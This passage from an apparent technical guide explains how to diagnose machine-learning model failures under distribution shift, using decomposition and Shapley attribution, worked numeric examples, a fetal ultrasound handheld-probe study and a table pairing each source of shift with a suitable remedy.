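An invented example with three groups shows how the parts add up.

| Group | Share in training | Share in deployment | Share in shared mix | Old error rate | New error rate |
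|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 0.50 |

The shared mix comes from 0.8 × 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.218 for group A and 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.133 for group B, rescaled to add up to 1. Average error is 0.080 in training, 0.107 on the shared mix with the old error rates, 0.145 on the shared mix with the new ones, and 0.285 in deployment. The three parts are the differences between successive averages, about 0.027, 0.038 and 0.140.

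The shared distribution can be defined in other ways. For example, making s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x) would give 0.030, 0.040 and 0.135. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions depended little on the choice of definition.

Each of these parts corresponds to a type of shift, which can have several sources. Group C may be missing from the training data because someone excluded it or because the company has since entered a new market. Group B's error rate may have risen because of different labelling rules, different software, an omitted variable or a real change in behaviour.

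The decomposition can still narrow the search. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of a model that predicts employment. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in p(y|x) and about two points to the other parts. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

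In another experiment, they trained a model on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Nearly all of the 17-point loss came from cases absent in training, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, the same part was still the largest, at 5.2 points, yet reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A large third part therefore does not always mean that developers must collect new data, since the cases may be rare rather than absent.

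The method can also show why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues examined a network trained on satellite images to make its features match between old and new data. Matching reduced the loss caused by changes in the features' distribution from 7.4 points under ordinary training to 1.7. But it raised the loss caused by a changed relation between features and labels from zero to 5.3 points, so the network did no better on the new images.

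### Experiments that isolate a source

To identify a source directly, developers can change one thing at a time and hold the rest constant:

- Replay stored, labelled data from the training period through the deployed pipeline, as described earlier, to isolate the effect of processing.
- Draw a random sample of deployment items and label them by the original rules. If the labels differ from those already in use, the labelling has changed. If the labels agree but the model does badly in the setting it was meant for, soon after training, then biased collection is the likeliest source.
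- Compare two settings at the same date, using the same pipeline and labelling rules. This isolates the effect of the setting.
- Compare two dates in the same setting, again with the same pipeline and rules. This isolates change over time.

The pipeline test is usually a sensible first step because it needs no new labels. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) similarly recommends ruling out causes inside the system before looking outside it.

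The last two experiments work best together. Suppose a company trained a detector at its head office in 2024, and it does badly at a branch in 2026. The company has labelled samples from both places and both years. These invented figures show the detector's recall.

| Place | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head office | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Branch | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Recall fell by 0.30 between the head office in 2024 and the branch in 2026. Time lowered recall by 0.20 at the head office and 0.25 at the branch, while the move lowered it by 0.05 in 2024 and 0.10 in 2026. Averaging over the two orders attributes 0.225 to time and 0.075 to the move. These averages are called Shapley values, and they always add up to the total. The company should concentrate on recent malware, since a detector that stayed at the head office would still have lost 0.20 of the 0.30.

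*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to attribute a model's performance loss to differences in images and in labelling. The model outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, and the data comprised scans from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. When the researchers trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, they attributed an average loss of 7.4% in the overlap score to labelling and 1.6% to the images. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, they attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to labelling.

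Each time, the method attributed the larger average loss to the factor that the researchers had meant to change, but individual results varied widely, with standard deviations larger than these averages. Gordaliza and colleagues also used reweighting to estimate the combinations they could not observe, and they have yet to test the method on data where the true contributions are known. They suspect that some of the smaller losses arose because different annotators labelled different cases, which would mean that the experiment changed two things at once.

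### A fetal ultrasound model on a handheld probe

A study of fetal ultrasound shows how several sources can contribute to one failure. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, trained a small neural network on images from hospital machines in the Netherlands to outline a fetus's head and calculate its circumference. The average error was 2.34 mm on other images from the same collection. They then tested the network on 18 images from a $1,350 handheld probe at a clinic in the US state of Georgia, and compared its results with measurements the same sonographer had made on hospital equipment the same day.

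The first problem was that the network takes wide images, but the probe produces tall ones. Resizing an image directly squashes the head to less than half its proper height relative to its width. Letterboxing keeps the proportions and fills the empty space with black. A third method uses letterboxing to find the head, then crops the image around it and runs the network again.

| Images and preparation | Average error |
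|---|---|
| Hospital images | 2.34 mm |
| Handheld images, direct resizing | 49.45 mm |
| Handheld images, letterboxing | 16.59 mm |
| Handheld images, letterboxing and cropping | 16.12 mm |

All three tests used the same handheld images and the same network, so processing alone explains the difference between 49.45 and 16.12 mm. Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the degradation to processing, which is roughly right if the errors are compared on a logarithmic scale. In millimetres, however, better processing removed 33 of the 47 mm by which the error had grown, or 71%.

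The remaining error was still 6.9 times the error on hospital images, but some of it came from the reference measurement, y, rather than the network. When the researchers compared the network's estimates with outlines traced by hand on the handheld images, the average error fell from 16.12 to 10.48 mm. The tracings differed from the hospital measurements by 10.44 mm on average. For ten patients, the sonographer had also measured the head on the handheld image. Those measurements differed from the hospital's by 14.38 mm, and the network's differed by 12.69 mm.

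The tracings are an imperfect standard. A single non-expert made them and could see the hospital measurement, which may have made the two agree more closely. The researchers also excluded ten cases in which the tracing and the hospital record differed by more than 10%, because they concluded that the record did not belong to the image. Those exclusions may be correct, but they also remove the largest disagreements.

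The study also does not establish how much of the remaining error comes from the probe. The clinic's patients were in late pregnancy, with an average fetal head circumference of 312 mm, while the Dutch images came from women between about 13 and 40 weeks pregnant. The same percentage error is larger in millimetres on a larger head. Running the network on hospital images of the Georgia patients taken the same day would have kept the patients and the date constant and changed only the equipment.

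Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Further training on two handheld images raised the network's error in reproducing the tracings from 9.49 to 11.79 mm. Larger sets of up to 27 images did not improve significantly on the original network, although a study of 18 patients could only have detected a gain of about 3 mm or more.

The other remedy was to add a constant, which the researchers estimated from the other patients each time. In all ten cases, the network's measurement was smaller than the sonographer's on the same handheld image, by 8.12 mm on average, and the constant cut the disagreement to 3.49 mm. The same kind of correction increased the disagreement with the hospital measurements from 15.74 to 17.43 mm, because the network's measurements were not consistently larger or smaller than the hospital's. A clinic could therefore use the constant to reproduce its own sonographer's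 measurements, but not the hospital's.

### Matching the remedy to the source

A remedy that works for one source can be useless or harmful for another.

| What the tests found | Remedy | Remedy that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different processing | Restore the old settings, or rebuild the training data with the new ones and retrain | Adjusting the class frequencies, which leaves the inputs wrong |
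| Biased collection | Reweight by the chance of selection, or collect the missing kinds of case | Collecting more data in the same way |
| Inconsistent labelling | Relabel the data by one set of rules | Reweighting, which keeps the wrong labels |
| New setting with different class frequencies | Adjust the class frequencies | Making the images look alike, which leaves the frequencies wrong |
| New setting with different equipment | Calibrate the measurements or correct the images | Adjusting the class frequencies |
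| Change in what members of a class look like | Label recent examples and retrain | Reweighting old examples that no longer resemble current ones |

The new setting has two rows because a move can change several things, and someone has to find out which ones changed. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting for class frequencies when the images have changed can severely distort a model's probabilities. Castro and colleagues see no clear statistical solution for inconsistent labelling unless developers know how the labelling rules changed, so people may have to relabel some of the data, which is slow.

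A failure still needs a diagnosis even if the model is retrained on recent labelled data, because the new model then depends on any processing fault in those data, as with detectors trained on CICFlowMeter's faulty records. If an engineer later repairs the failed join, a model retrained while the join was broken will underestimate the risk that inactive users will leave.

Developers can estimate whether a repair is worthwhile before making it. Leest and colleagues reproduce the observed faults on old labelled data, for example by deleting ages as often as they are now missing. They weight the old records to resemble the current population, using only features that the faults have not affected, and run the model with and without one of the faults. The difference in its score is the expected benefit of repairing that fault. In experiments with simulated faults, accounting for the changed population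 generally made these estimates more accurate. The method works only for faults that engineers have identified and whose effects they can reproduce. The estimate also needs updating as the population changes, because a failed join can do much more harm in one group of users than in another.
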